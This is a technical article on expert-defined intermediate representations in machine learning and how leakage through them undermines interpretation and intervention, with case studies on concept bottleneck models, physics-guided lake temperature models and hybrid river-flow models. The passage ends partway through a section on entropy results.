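# Expert-defined intermediate representations: when they help oversight and when they hide leakage

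## What expert-defined representations are and what leakage means

An expert-defined representation is a quantity that experts have chosen and named, and that a machine-learning model takes as input, computes on the way to its output, or must satisfy as a constraint. Examples include soil moisture in a river model, relative humidity in a climate model, "has a hooked beak" in a bird classifier, and "is honest" in a reward model (a model that scores a language model's answers). Most of the numbers inside a neural network have no such names, and their meaning is hard to see. People can inspect a named quantity and change it if necessary, so some designs for overseeing AI systems route decisions through named concepts. This works only if the names are accurate. Leakage means that information reaches the prediction by a route that the names don't describe, so people may think they understand a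 model better than they do.

Building knowledge into learning systems is older than deep learning. Weather forecasters have combined physical models with statistics since the 1950s, and in the 1990s researchers built neural networks out of logical rules, as von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues recount in *Informed Machine Learning* (2019). The present field, knowledge-guided machine learning, took its programme from *Theory-guided Data Science* by Karpatne, Atluri and colleagues (2016; journal version 2017). They warned of cases like Google Flu Trends, which used search queries to estimate doctor visits for influenza in the United States. After early success, it overestimated the visits by more than a factor of two. Scientific problems often have many variables and few representative examples, so a spurious relationship can look good even on test data. The article proposed ruling out models that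 contradict known science and judging models by "Accuracy + Simplicity + Consistency". Karpatne and colleagues also expected such models to be easier to interpret, but that is a separate claim, since a model can give physically sensible outputs for reasons that nobody can follow.

### Where expertise enters a model

Expert knowledge can enter a model through its inputs, a named intermediate layer, fixed equations after the network, or a penalty during training. The survey by von Rueden and colleagues has a similar division, but it also includes checking the finished model. People can compare the model's outputs with known constraints and discard any that conflict, which tests the model without changing it.

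Experts can decide which variables a model receives as inputs. *PHASE* (2025), a framework for approximating large scientific simulations, starts from thousands of candidate variables, keeps those that are causally relevant according to domain knowledge, and groups them, for example into fixed features of the environment, weather over time and properties of soil layers. River models take in the weather and attributes of the catchment, the area of land that drains to one point on a river. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026) uses 21 attributes for British catchments, including area, median elevation, the clay fraction of the soil, woodland cover and reservoir capacity. Choosing the inputs limits the information available to a model, but not how the model uses it.

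The network in such river models is often an LSTM (long short-term memory network). It processes a time series one step at a time and keeps a memory, using learned gates to control what is added, kept and output. The LSTM in *NeuralHydrology* (2019) predicts one day's flow from the last 365 days of weather. *Beware of complexity bias* (2026) still counts the LSTM among the best-performing models for river flow, although *From hydrological laws to catchment models* reports a model built on physical processes that matches deep learning on three continents. Hydrologists score these predictions with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's summed squared error to that of always predicting the mean flow. A perfect model scores 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0. A model that scores 0.75 has a quarter of the squared error of always predicting the mean.

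A network with a named middle layer first estimates quantities that people recognise, then predicts from those estimates. Concept bottleneck models do this for images, using concepts such as "black wings" to predict a bird's species. *Knowledge-guided Machine Learning* (Karpatne, Jia and Kumar, 2024) describes a similar approach for farmland, in which linked networks estimate intermediate quantities such as carbon dioxide fluxes and soil ammonium.

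When fixed equations follow the network, the network supplies only some of the numbers the equations need. In *Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning* (2025), an LSTM outputs the parameters of HBV, a long-established river model. A squashing function limits each output to between 0 and 1, a second step rescales it to the range allowed for that parameter, and HBV's equations then compute the flow.

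A penalty leaves the structure of the network alone and changes the goal of its training. Training ordinarily minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. In the version that von Rueden and colleagues give, the loss has three weighted terms:

λ₁ × (error on labelled examples) + λ₂ × (complexity of the model) + λ₃ × (violation of prior knowledge)

Adombi (2025), in *Scientific machine learning in Hydrology*, gives the last term for hydraulic conductivity ρ, which measures how easily water moves through the ground and should lie between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻². The violation is max(0, ρ − 10⁻²) + max(0, 10⁻⁶ − ρ), which is zero inside the range and grows with the distance outside it. An estimate of 0.03 has a violation of 0.02. An estimate of 10⁻⁸ is a hundred times below the minimum, but its violation is less than a millionth, and the loss then squares it. In practice, this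 penalty constrains only the upper end of the range unless the modeller works with logarithms.

*Knowledge Integration in Differentiable Models* (2026) distinguishes soft biases, which are penalties, from hard biases, which are exact equations built into the model as layers. A model can violate a soft bias wherever the gain in fit outweighs the penalty. The built-in equations always hold, but a flexible part elsewhere in the model may still undo their effect.

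### What oversight asks of a representation

A person can supervise a model through a named quantity only if they can read the quantity and check it against something independent of the model, and if correcting it affects the prediction as expected.

Reading requires the value to mean what its name means and the prediction to follow from the named values. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, call a model interpretable in this sense when a person can trace its output only to the levels of meaningful concepts. Checking requires a second source, such as a probe in the soil or an ornithologist looking at the same photograph. Some quantities have almost no second source. Karpatne and colleagues point out that even boreholes give a poor view of water moving below the surface, so a model's estimate of that flow may have a clear name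 but no measurement to compare it with.

To correct the model, a person intervenes by replacing a predicted concept value with the right one. A radiologist who sees bone spurs on an X-ray can enter that fact, and the diagnosis should change as a colleague would expect. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, lists three criteria by which researchers usually judge concept-based models: the accuracy of the final prediction, the accuracy of the concepts, and "intervenability", meaning that predictions improve as people supply more true concept values. Concept accuracy corresponds to checking and intervenability to correcting. No criterion on the list corresponds to reading, and the field has no agreed, measurable definition of interpretability to use for it. A model can therefore do well on all three criteria while its concept values carry information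 beyond what their names describe.

### Four forms of leakage

Target leakage occurs when an input derives from the outcome, follows from it or stands in for it, so that the test score overstates what the model learned. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a study that predicted high blood pressure from data that included the use of blood-pressure drugs. Such a model does well on old records and is of little use for a new patient whom no doctor has yet diagnosed. Their taxonomy has eight types of leakage in three groups:

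- The training and test data lack a clean separation. There may be no test set at all, researchers may preprocess the two sets together or select features on both, or the same record may sit in each.
- The model uses features that are not legitimate, such as a proxy for the outcome. This group is a single type, and it is what "target leakage" means here.
- The test set does not come from the population that the scientific claim is about. It may contain data from before the training period, depend on the training data (the same patients in both), or be a biased sample.

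Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers from 17 fields that documented such errors, affecting 294 studies, a total they regard as a lower bound. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers from 30 fields and 648 affected studies. These totals cover all eight types, and illegitimate features appear in seven of the 41 entries. One entry is Kapoor and Narayanan's own study of civil-war prediction, where four papers had reported that complex models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. One of the four had used proxies for the target. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no longer substantively better in any of the four papers.

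They do not divide illegitimate features any further, because whether a feature is legitimate depends on the problem and takes domain knowledge to judge. A feature can sound reasonable and still be illegitimate. For example, "takes blood-pressure medication" is a sensible medical variable, and only someone who asks when a doctor would know it can see the problem.

Identity leakage happens when a model uses descriptive inputs to recognise which place or object a record belongs to, rather than for what they describe. This takes very little information. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* has 604 British catchments outside its held-out group, each with 21 attributes. Singling out one of the 604 takes log₂ 604, or about 9.2 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Even if each attribute recorded only whether a catchment was above or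 below the median, the 21 attributes could supply up to 21 bits, though fewer in practice because they overlap. A network that can tell catchments apart can store how each one behaved, which helps it when the test covers other years in the same catchments. Testing on catchments that were absent from training removes that advantage.

Accuracy on familiar rivers therefore doesn't show what the attributes contributed. *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* (2019) concludes that catchment attributes appear to contain enough information to distinguish diverse responses to rainfall. A network could produce that result by learning how soil and slope affect a river, or by using the attributes as a label for each river.

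Representation leakage occurs when a concept value that the model learns carries more information about the target, or about other concepts, than the true concept does. The measure is mutual information, I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B), where H(A) is the uncertainty about A in bits and H(A | B) is the uncertainty that remains once B is known. For example, a fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty. A report of the toss carries 1 bit about it if the report is always right, about 0.53 bits if it is right nine times in ten, and none if it is unrelated to the toss.

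*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that this kind of leakage typically arises when the middle layer passes on graded values such as 0.7 instead of a yes or no. This leakage damages both interpretation and intervention, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that uses a local biopsy to predict concepts such as tumour grade, then recommends cancer treatment from those concepts. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the model learns to store signs of spread in its value for tumour grade, a clinician who reads that value misunderstands the recommendation, and one who corrects the grade may erase the information about spread.

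Parisini and colleagues turn the definition into two scores between 0 and 1, one for extra information about the target and one for extra information that concepts carry about each other. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both for four kinds of concept model, with one training run each. The target scores ranged from 0.002 to 0.108. The lowest came from a design that predicts the label from the image rather than from the concepts, so a low score can also mean that the model doesn't use its concept layer to make the prediction.

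Constraint overwriting happens when a flexible learned part of a model cancels or reshapes the expert structure attached to it. A simple example is a hybrid model that predicts P(x) + r(x), where P is the output of scientific equations and r is a correction learned by a neural network. If r is flexible enough and receives the same inputs as P, training can push r(x) towards y − P(x), where y is the observed outcome. The sum then fits the training data equally well even if P is wrong. The equations are still in the model, but they no longer account for the prediction. A less obvious version can occur in hybrid river models, where a network keeps changing the parameters inside the equations. A high Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) doesn't rule out either problem, because NSE measures only how well predicted flow matches observed flow. Researchers can test for both with a nonsense control, in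 which they replace the expert content with random or deliberately wrong content, retrain the model, and check whether performance drops.

### An example with two coins

Representation leakage can occur even when concept accuracy is perfect. Let C and U be independent tosses of a fair coin, with target Y = U. A model can determine both results from its input, but its middle layer has only one named concept, C, represented by a number between 0 and 1. The final stage receives only that number.

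| True C | U, and so Y | Reported value of C | Rounded | Prediction of Y | Prediction after a person writes in the true C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 (right) | 1 (right) |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 (right) | 1 (wrong) |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 (right) | 0 (wrong) |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 (right) | 0 (right) |

Rounding the reported value ĉ always gives the true C, so a check of the concept finds no errors. The true C does not help predict Y. The uncertainty about Y is 1 bit with or without C, so I(C; Y) = 0. But each of the four reported values occurs with only one value of Y, so knowing ĉ removes all the uncertainty, and I(ĉ; Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. A final stage that divides the scale at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 predicts Y perfectly. The target-leakage score of Parisini and colleagues takes its maximum of 1 here. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and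 colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different quantity, the information that ĉ adds about Y once C is known, which is also 1 bit.

Now a person intervenes and replaces the model's value for C with the true one, 1 or 0. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though the person made no mistake and the model's concept was already right. In the table, the final stage treats 1 like 0.9 and 0 like 0.1, but no other rule would do better, because its answer can now depend only on C, which is unrelated to Y. Parisini and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. Two models for computer-generated images of simple shapes both had perfect accuracy on concepts and on the task. When given the true concepts, one matched a final stage trained on true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short.

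Ordinary training can favour the leak. Suppose the loss is the task error plus λ times the concept error, both measured as cross-entropy in bits, so the error is −log₂ p when the model gives probability p to the true answer. Reporting 0.9 and 0.7 where the true value is 1, and 0.1 and 0.3 where it is 0, raises the concept error by an average of 0.33 bits compared with reporting exact values. The leak reduces the task error by a full bit, because without it the model can only guess. It therefore lowers the total loss for every λ below 3, and a model that used smaller gaps between the values could make the leak worthwhile at higher weights too. Parisini and colleagues likewise found in their experiments that stronger concept supervision reduced leakage without removing it.

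Rounding the value before the final stage receives it stops this leak, but not every leak. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work in which plain yes/no concepts still leaked, though less. Rounding also leaves the model at 50% accuracy, because the concept set is incomplete, meaning that it does not contain everything needed to predict the target. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are usually incomplete in practice, and that some leakage is then acceptable and even necessary, provided that the extra information is kept separate from the value that a person overwrites. In the coin example, the designer could add a residual channel, an unnamed value that encodes U and is passed along with C. Overwriting C with its true value would then leave accuracy at 100%. But C would have no influence on the prediction, so a person reading the named layer would learn nothing about why the model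 predicts what it does.

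## Lake temperature models that must respect water density

Water is densest at about 4 °C, and in a settled lake denser water lies below lighter water. In summer the water therefore gets colder with depth, while under winter ice the deepest water is often the warmest. A known equation gives water's density from its temperature, so we can check whether a model's predicted temperatures put denser water below lighter water without further measurements. This is useful because measurements are scarce. According to *Physics-Guided Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2020), fewer than 1% of the lakes that the US Geological Survey studies have 100 or more days of temperature observations.

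### A penalty for impossible profiles

Karpatne, Watkins and colleagues (2017), in *Physics-guided Neural Networks (PGNN)*, turned the density rule into a training penalty. Their physics-guided neural network predicts the temperature Y at one depth on one day. Its inputs include the depth, the day of the year, air temperature, wind speed and solar radiation. A standard equation converts the prediction into a density ρ in kilograms per cubic metre:

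ρ = 1000 × [1 − (Y + 288.9414) × (Y − 3.9863)² / (508929.2 × (Y + 68.12963))]

The squared term is zero at 3.9863 °C, where the density reaches its maximum of 1000. For each pair of neighbouring depths, half a metre apart, the penalty is max(0, ρ of the upper water − ρ of the lower water). The training loss includes this penalty, averaged over all pairs and days and multiplied by a weight.

Suppose the network predicts 12 °C at a depth of 10 m and 13 °C at 10.5 m. The densities are 999.526 and 999.406, so the penalty is 0.120. Swapping the two temperatures reduces it to zero. The same one-degree error gives a much smaller penalty in cold water, only 0.008 for 4 °C water above 5 °C water, because density hardly changes near its maximum. The penalty therefore corrects warm summer profiles much more strongly than cold ones.

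The penalty needs no temperature measurements, so it can be applied to days and depths that nobody sampled. Lake Mendota in Wisconsin had 13,543 temperature observations, and Mille Lacs in Minnesota had 7,072. Karpatne and colleagues trained on 3,000 observations from each lake and applied the penalty to 662,781 unlabelled combinations of day and depth for Mendota and 299,796 for Mille Lacs.

On Mille Lacs, a plain network's predictions broke the density rule on about 73% of days. Adding the penalty, and a simulator's temperature estimate as an extra input, brought the rate close to zero. However, Karpatne and colleagues measured these rates on the same unlabelled data they had applied the penalty to. The result shows that a network can learn to obey the rule where training enforces it, but it is weaker evidence that the network would obey the rule in new years or on other lakes.

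### What the rule and the simulator each contributed

The simulator is the General Lake Model, which calculates from the weather how a lake gains, mixes and loses heat. It contains much more expertise than the density rule. To separate the two contributions, Karpatne and colleagues also trained a network that received the simulator's estimate but no penalty. Jia, Karpatne and colleagues (2018), in *Physics Guided Recurrent Neural Networks for Modeling Dynamical Systems*, made the same comparison with an LSTM. Both studies measured root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference from the observed temperature. These are their results for Lake Mendota:

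| Model | Error, 2017 network | Error, 2018 LSTM | Pairs of depths in the wrong order, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator alone | 2.77 °C | 2.65 °C | 0.5% |
| Network alone | 2.07 °C | 1.60 °C | 20.2% |
| Network with simulator estimate | 1.93 °C | 1.61 °C | 18.0% |
| Network with simulator estimate and density penalty | 1.79 °C | 1.48 °C | 7.3% |

In 2017 the simulator's estimate and the penalty each reduced the error by 0.14 °C. In 2018 the estimate made no difference, while the penalty reduced the error by 0.13 °C. The estimate probably helped only in 2017 because that year's network had no memory and received little data about the preceding weather. The simulator's estimate reflects heat that the lake stored over earlier weeks, which an LSTM can infer without the simulator.

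Giving the networks a physically consistent estimate as input did not make their predictions consistent. On Mille Lacs, the network with the simulator input but no penalty still broke the density rule on about 72% of days. Its error was between the full model's 0.73 °C and the plain network's 1.18 °C. The simulator's error was 1.69 °C.

Neither study included a nonsense control, such as a penalty that enforced a false density rule. Some of the gain in accuracy could therefore come from smoother profiles rather than from correct physics.

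### Is an estimate of the target a legitimate input?

Using a simulated temperature as an input to a network that predicts the real one could be target leakage, depending on where the estimate comes from. The simulator, the General Lake Model, computes its estimate from weather data that would also be available when someone used the network. In the main experiments, Karpatne and colleagues calibrated the simulator (adjusted its settings to fit a particular lake) using only the 3,000 training observations. The input is therefore legitimate in those experiments, though the score measures the simulator and network together.

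The experiments with smaller training sets are less clear. The paper describes one calibration of the simulator, on 3,000 observations, but it reports networks trained on as few as 800. If those networks received the same simulator output, it carried information from 2,200 observations that the plain network was not trained on. Under the paper's rule for dividing the data, those observations would also belong to the enlarged test period, so information from the test data would have leaked into the networks' input.

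Pre-training avoids this problem. In *Physics Guided RNNs for Modeling Dynamical Systems* (2018), Jia, Willard and colleagues first trained an LSTM to reproduce the output of a simulator, then continued training it on real measurements. Because the simulator was uncalibrated, no measurements from the lake could reach the network through its settings. The finished network did not need the simulator. They also tried penalizing the network for breaking energy conservation, which happens when the change in the lake's heat doesn't equal the heat entering minus the heat leaving.

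With 2% of the training data, about 160 measurements, the plain LSTM had an error of 2.31 °C. The energy penalty reduced this to 2.16 °C, pre-training on simulated data to 1.65 °C, and the two together to 1.59 °C. With all 8,037 measurements, the four errors ranged from 1.38 to 1.49 °C. Pre-training thus helped much more than the energy penalty, mainly when real data were scarce.

The 2020 paper came closer to a nonsense control by giving the simulator wrong facts about Lake Mendota. Again with about 160 measurements, the network had an error of 2.15 °C without pre-training and 1.59 °C after pre-training on the standard simulation. Simulating the lake with Florida's weather gave an error of 1.76 °C, which kept about 70% of the benefit. Simulating a lake shaped like a martini glass gave 2.22 °C, which was no benefit. The network could adapt to the wrong climate more easily than to a badly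 wrong shape.

The approach also worked beyond Mendota. *Process-guided deep learning predictions of lake water temperature* (2019) combined pre-training with the energy penalty on 68 lakes. The median error was 1.65 °C, compared with 1.78 °C for deep learning alone and 2.03 °C for the simulator. In two lakes studied in detail, the combination performed best only when the simulated data were more varied than the real training data.

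### Building the rule into the network

The difference between a penalty and a built-in rule matters most when modellers want a range of predictions to express uncertainty. One method, Monte Carlo dropout, makes many predictions, each with a different random set of the network's units switched off. Even if training with a penalty has put the full network's densities in order, switching off units can change them slightly and reverse two that are nearly equal.

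Daw, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Physics-Guided Architecture (PGA) of Neural Networks for Quantifying Uncertainty*, made the order part of the calculation. Their network works down the lake and predicts how much the density increases at each step:

density at this depth = density at the depth above + max(0, a)

Here a is the number the network computes for that step. If a is negative, the density stays the same. Dropout can change the size of an increase but cannot turn it into a decrease.

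They tested this design on Lake Mendota, with 35,213 observations, and on Falling Creek Reservoir in Virginia, with 7,588. They trained on the first four years and tested on the rest. The results below come from models trained on 40% of the available training data, with 100 dropout samples for each input. "Violations" are the share of neighbouring depths in the wrong order.

| Lake and model | Error, single samples | Error, average of samples | Violations, single samples | Violations, average of samples |
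|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendota, plain LSTM | 2.25 °C | 1.63 °C | 32% | 10% |
| Mendota, density penalty | 2.30 °C | 1.62 °C | 34% | 12% |
| Mendota, built-in rule | 2.09 °C | 1.63 °C | 1% | 0% |
| Falling Creek, plain LSTM | 2.96 °C | 2.27 °C | 28% | 7% |
| Falling Creek, density penalty | 2.84 °C | 2.12 °C | 27% | 8% |
| Falling Creek, built-in rule | 2.19 °C | 1.88 °C | 0% | 0% |

The penalty had almost no effect on consistency here, even after averaging. Daw and colleagues tested only one penalised model per lake, so a heavier penalty might have worked better. But in experiments by Jia, Willard and colleagues, the error rose sharply once the density penalty's weight passed 3,000. The built-in rule nearly eliminated violations. It also improved the averaged prediction at Falling Creek, but not at Mendota.

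The guarantee applies to the density layer, not to the final temperature. Density alone doesn't determine temperature, because water has the same density (999.968 kg/m³) at about 2 °C and at about 6 °C. Daw and colleagues therefore added a small learned network that predicts temperature from the density and all the original inputs. This extra freedom probably explains the remaining 1% of violations at Mendota.

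The final stage also receives the original inputs, which include the simulator's temperature estimate, so it could rely on that estimate and largely ignore the density. This weakens the density layer as an explanation of the predicted temperature. Training rewards accurate densities but doesn't require the temperature to follow from them. Changing the density and measuring the effect on the predicted temperature could test whether it does. Daw and colleagues report no such test, and they gave every model the simulator's estimate, so their results do not show how much that estimate contributed.

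The 2017 penalty has no such gap, because a fixed equation calculates density from the predicted temperature. The density therefore cannot contain any information that the temperature does not.

### What the density check catches and misses

The density check can find errors where there are no measurements. On 2 October 2012, Mille Lacs had temperature observations at three depths. The network with the simulator input but no penalty made predictions reasonably close to all three, so its measured error was low. Below 6 m, however, its predicted density began to fall with depth, which violates the density rule.

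A physically possible profile can also be wrong. In summer, Mendota averages 20.9 °C at the surface and 10.5 °C at a depth of 24 m. A model that predicted 15.7 °C everywhere would be wrong by about 5 °C at both depths and would still pass the density check. In the 2018 comparison, the simulator had the fewest violations and the largest error, so a low violation rate is not evidence of accuracy.

The energy check can catch some of these errors, such as a lake that warms without gaining heat. But its equation leaves out smaller processes, including heat exchange with the lake bed, so the modellers allowed a mismatch of up to 24 watts per square metre. *Physics-Guided Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery* warns that enforcing the simplified equation too strictly can make predictions worse. The same concern applies to river models that must conserve water. The density rule is closer to exact,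 but its equation considers only temperature, so it would mislead in a lake with salty bottom water.

### Lake models since 2024

Researchers still use the density check. *Information fusion and machine learning for sensitivity analysis using physics knowledge* (2026) uses the 2017 Mendota data and density rule as a test problem. Density also helps define which lakes a model covers. *Physics-Guided Foundation Model for Scientific Discovery* (2025) studies lakes where the bottom water is denser than the surface water by more than 0.05 kilograms per cubic metre. In *Modular compositional learning improves 1D hydrodynamic lake model performance*, Ladwig, Daw and colleagues (2024) went further than a penalty by putting deep learning inside a physical lake model to estimate the uncertain processes. This hybrid predicted water temperature better than both the physical model alone and two other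 deep-learning models.

In *LakeFM*, Neog, Fatemi and colleagues (2026) left the density rule out of training and used it only as a check. They trained one model on measurements from many real lakes and on simulated data, then counted how often predicted summer temperatures rose with depth, which breaks the rule. Across 100 simulated lakes the model had not seen, LakeFM broke the rule less often than the general forecasting model Chronos 2 in a large majority of cases, and less often than a second model, iTransformer, in 98%.

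The simulated data offer a simpler explanation for this than the emergent ability that Neog and colleagues describe. All but four of their simulated lakes are versions of Falling Creek Reservoir that differ only in the growth and sinking of algae. LakeFM had trained on other versions of the same reservoir, produced by a simulator that rarely breaks the density rule. The test therefore shows that a model can learn the rule from examples, but not that it will follow the rule in an unfamiliar real lake. Predictions for unseen real lakes became much worse when Neog and colleagues left out the simulated data, which agrees with the earlier evidence that the knowledge built into the simulator is useful even when it enters only through training data.

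## River-flow models whose neural part overwrites the hydrology

In the lake model with a built-in density rule, a learned stage came after the density layer and could ignore it. Hybrid river models put the scientific equations last, so all the predicted flow has to come out of them, and the neural network only supplies numbers they need. Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored*, describe this as arguably the most constrained way to build physics into such a model. In tests on British rivers, however, a network could cancel much of the structure the equations impose by changing those numbers from day to day.

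### A catchment as linked stores of water

A conceptual river model treats a catchment as a few stores of water, often called buckets, which fill, drain into one another and feed the river. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket*, used the Simple Hydrological Model (SHM), a slightly altered version of HBV. It has five stores: snow, soil, fast flow, interflow (water moving through shallow ground) and baseflow (the slow supply from groundwater). Rain and melted snow enter the soil, except that on very wet days the excess goes to the fast-flow store. Some soil water evaporates. The amount that drains further depends on how full the soil is:

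water leaving the soil = water entering the soil × (s / s_max)^β

Here, s is the water in the soil store, s_max is its capacity, and β controls how sharply drainage increases as the soil fills. The model divides the drained water between the interflow and baseflow stores. These two stores and the fast-flow store each release water in proportion to what they hold, q = s / k, so a store with a large k empties slowly. The river's flow is the sum of the three releases.

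SHM has eight parameters, including s_max, β and a value of k for each of the last three stores. Modellers traditionally calibrate them once for each catchment and keep them constant. In the hybrid, an LSTM takes the weather and 22 catchment attributes as input and outputs a new set of parameters every day, within fixed ranges. Training compares only the final flow with measurements, so the network gets no target values for the parameters or the stores.

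Some variation in the parameters is reasonable, because catchments behave differently in wet and dry seasons. But the network can influence the flow only through these parameters. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues point out that if the river model were perfect, the network would keep the parameters constant.

Letting the network change even one parameter each day gives it wide control over the predicted flow. Suppose a store holds s = 100 mm of water, the day's flow is q = s / k, and the network may choose any k from 1 to 500 days. The flow can then be anything from 0.2 to 100 mm. If the river carried 2 mm, k = 50 reproduces it, and if it carried 10 mm, k = 10 does. The equation holds every day, but it hardly limits the prediction, except that the store cannot release more water than it has. Choosing the right k from the weather is then much the same task as predicting the flow directly.

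### A nonsense control on British rivers

To find out how much the structure mattered, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues replaced SHM with two worse models and retrained the network each time. One was a single store with two parameters, k and a correction to evaporation. The other was a deliberately wrong model that served as a control. It had no fast-flow store, and it sent rain through the remaining stores in an implausible order, first baseflow, then interflow, then soil, before it reached the river.

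They trained on the years 1980 to 1997 and tested on 1998 to 2008 in 669 British catchments. The table gives the median NSE.

| Structure | Alone, constant parameters | With an LSTM setting the parameters daily |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model (SHM) | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Single store | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Deliberately wrong model | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| None (plain LSTM) | – | 0.87 |

The standard model scored 0.25 higher than the wrong one without the network, and adding the network reduced the difference to 0.04. With the network, the structure containing the least hydrology scored highest of the three. Even when the standard model was calibrated separately for each catchment, the wrong hybrid beat it in 60% of catchments. The hybrid might have done better still if its parameters had been allowed a wider range, because training pushed two of them to their lower limits, to reduce the delay in the first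 two stores.

Human interference with rivers does not explain the pattern. Reservoirs and water withdrawals put a fixed model at a disadvantage, so Acuña Espinoza and colleagues repeated the comparison on 60 nearly natural catchments that were large enough for daily data. The plain LSTM and the single-store hybrid both scored 0.88, the standard hybrid scored 0.87, and the wrong hybrid scored 0.82. The standard model alone stayed at 0.76.

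The wrong model still stored, delayed and conserved water, as real catchments do. The control therefore shows that the order and names of the stores had little effect on accuracy, but not that storing water was irrelevant.

The structure's one clear effect was harmful. The standard hybrid had an NSE below zero in 44 catchments, against only 3 for the plain LSTM. In 37 of those 44, the standard model alone had also done very badly, which suggests faulty rainfall or evaporation records. The plain LSTM can compensate for such errors, but the hybrid cannot adjust the amount of water that enters because it must conserve water.

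### Why matching soil moisture did not vindicate the structure

Besides their accuracy, hybrid models are attractive because their stores have names, so a modeller can read off quantities the model was never trained to predict, such as soil moisture. If such a quantity agrees with outside data, that seems to be evidence that the model works as its equations describe.

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared the water in the soil store with ERA5-Land, a global dataset that reconstructs past land conditions. They rescaled its values to between 0 and 1 and used the layer from 28 to 100 cm deep, which agreed best with all the models. The standard hybrid had a median correlation of 0.86, although its training included no soil-moisture data. The single-store hybrid had a median correlation of 0.82, and the deliberately wrong one 0.85.

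A check can't confirm that a model is right if a wrong model passes it almost as well. Rain makes soil wetter and evaporation dries it, and every model received both as inputs. Almost any store that fills with rain and slowly empties will therefore rise and fall at about the right times. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so a store that always held twice as much water as the real soil would still get a perfect score. The standard model with constant parameters also had a correlation of 0.86, so the network didn't improve the estimate.

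The plain LSTM also contains this information. In earlier work, Lees and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate model that estimates a quantity from a network's internal values. Their probe estimated soil moisture from an LSTM's memory with a median correlation of 0.90. Unlike the hybrid, a probe needs some soil-moisture data for training, but it can be as simple as a weighted sum and need few examples. Its success shows that the memory contains the information but doesn't establish that the network uses it to predict flow.

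There is better evidence that the standard hybrid kept part of its meaning. Its soil store had a median correlation of 0.96 with the soil store of the standard model alone. In catchment 15016, s_max and β rose in dry periods and fell in wet ones, a smooth seasonal pattern that a hydrologist can interpret. But in catchment 9002, where the network raised the NSE from 0.73 to 0.90, most of the parameters changed rapidly from day to day. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues attribute these rapid changes to processes missing from SHM, and conclude that the hybrid is only partly interpretable. The 0.96 correlation would be more convincing if the same figure were given for the wrong hybrid, because an unknown part of the correlation arises from both soil stores responding to the same rainfall.

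### Measuring how much the network changes

Neither accuracy nor soil moisture separated the right structure from the wrong one, so Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, looked at the network itself. A network attached to a correct river model should need to change the parameters very little once it has found the right ones, whereas a network attached to a model with the wrong structure has to keep changing them.

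Their measure of this activity is differential entropy, a version of entropy for continuous quantities:

H(X) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

Here p(x) is the probability density of the values that X takes over time. If the values are spread evenly over an interval of width w, H is log w. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. An interval of width 1 gives 0 nats, and one of width 0.1 gives −2.3. Negative values are normal, and a lower value means less variation. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues estimated the joint entropy of several quantities from the distances between neighbouring data points, which avoids assuming a particular shape for the distribution.

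They first tried the idea on artificial rivers. Using real rainfall and evaporation records from five catchments, they calculated the flow from a single store with the rule Q = S^β / k and a factor α that scales evaporation. The true values were α = 0.8, β = 1.2 and k = 24. They then trained hybrids with different structures on this flow:

- With the right structure, the network produced almost constant parameters and recovered 0.8, 1.2 and 24.
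- With structures that lacked the exponent β, the network kept varying k, raising it at low flow and reducing it at high flow.
- With an unnecessary extra parameter, a minimum level below which no water leaves the store, the network set that level to zero and recovered the other three values.

In the second case, k changes because the network supplies the nonlinearity missing from the equation. A linear store releases S / k, so to match S^1.2 / 24, its k must equal 24 / S^0.2, which is 15.1 when the store holds 10 mm and 9.6 when it holds 100 mm. All these hybrids fitted the flow almost perfectly, so NSE could not distinguish them.

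Measuring the entropy of the parameters gave a misleading ranking. The structure with the unnecessary parameter scored lower than the true one, because each extra parameter that hardly varies adds a large negative amount to the total. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore measured the entropy of the LSTM's hidden states instead, the internal values that it passes to its output layer at each step. Every network in a comparison has the same number of these, and all lie between −1 and 1. They used a plain LSTM trained on the same flow as a reference. Of the eight hybrid structures they tested, the five that contained the true equation had lower entropy than the plain LSTM, and the other three had higher entropy.

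### The results in nats

On the real British rivers, each network had 64 hidden states. The median entropies across 671 catchments were −151.2 nats for the plain LSTM, −128.2 for the wrong hybrid, −113.1 for the standard hybrid and −111.0 for the single-store hybrid. Multiplying the spread of all 64 values by c adds 64 × log c nats, so the wrong hybrid's gap from the plain LSTM is equivalent to every hidden state varying about 1.4 times as widely, and the standard hybrid's gap to 1.8 times.

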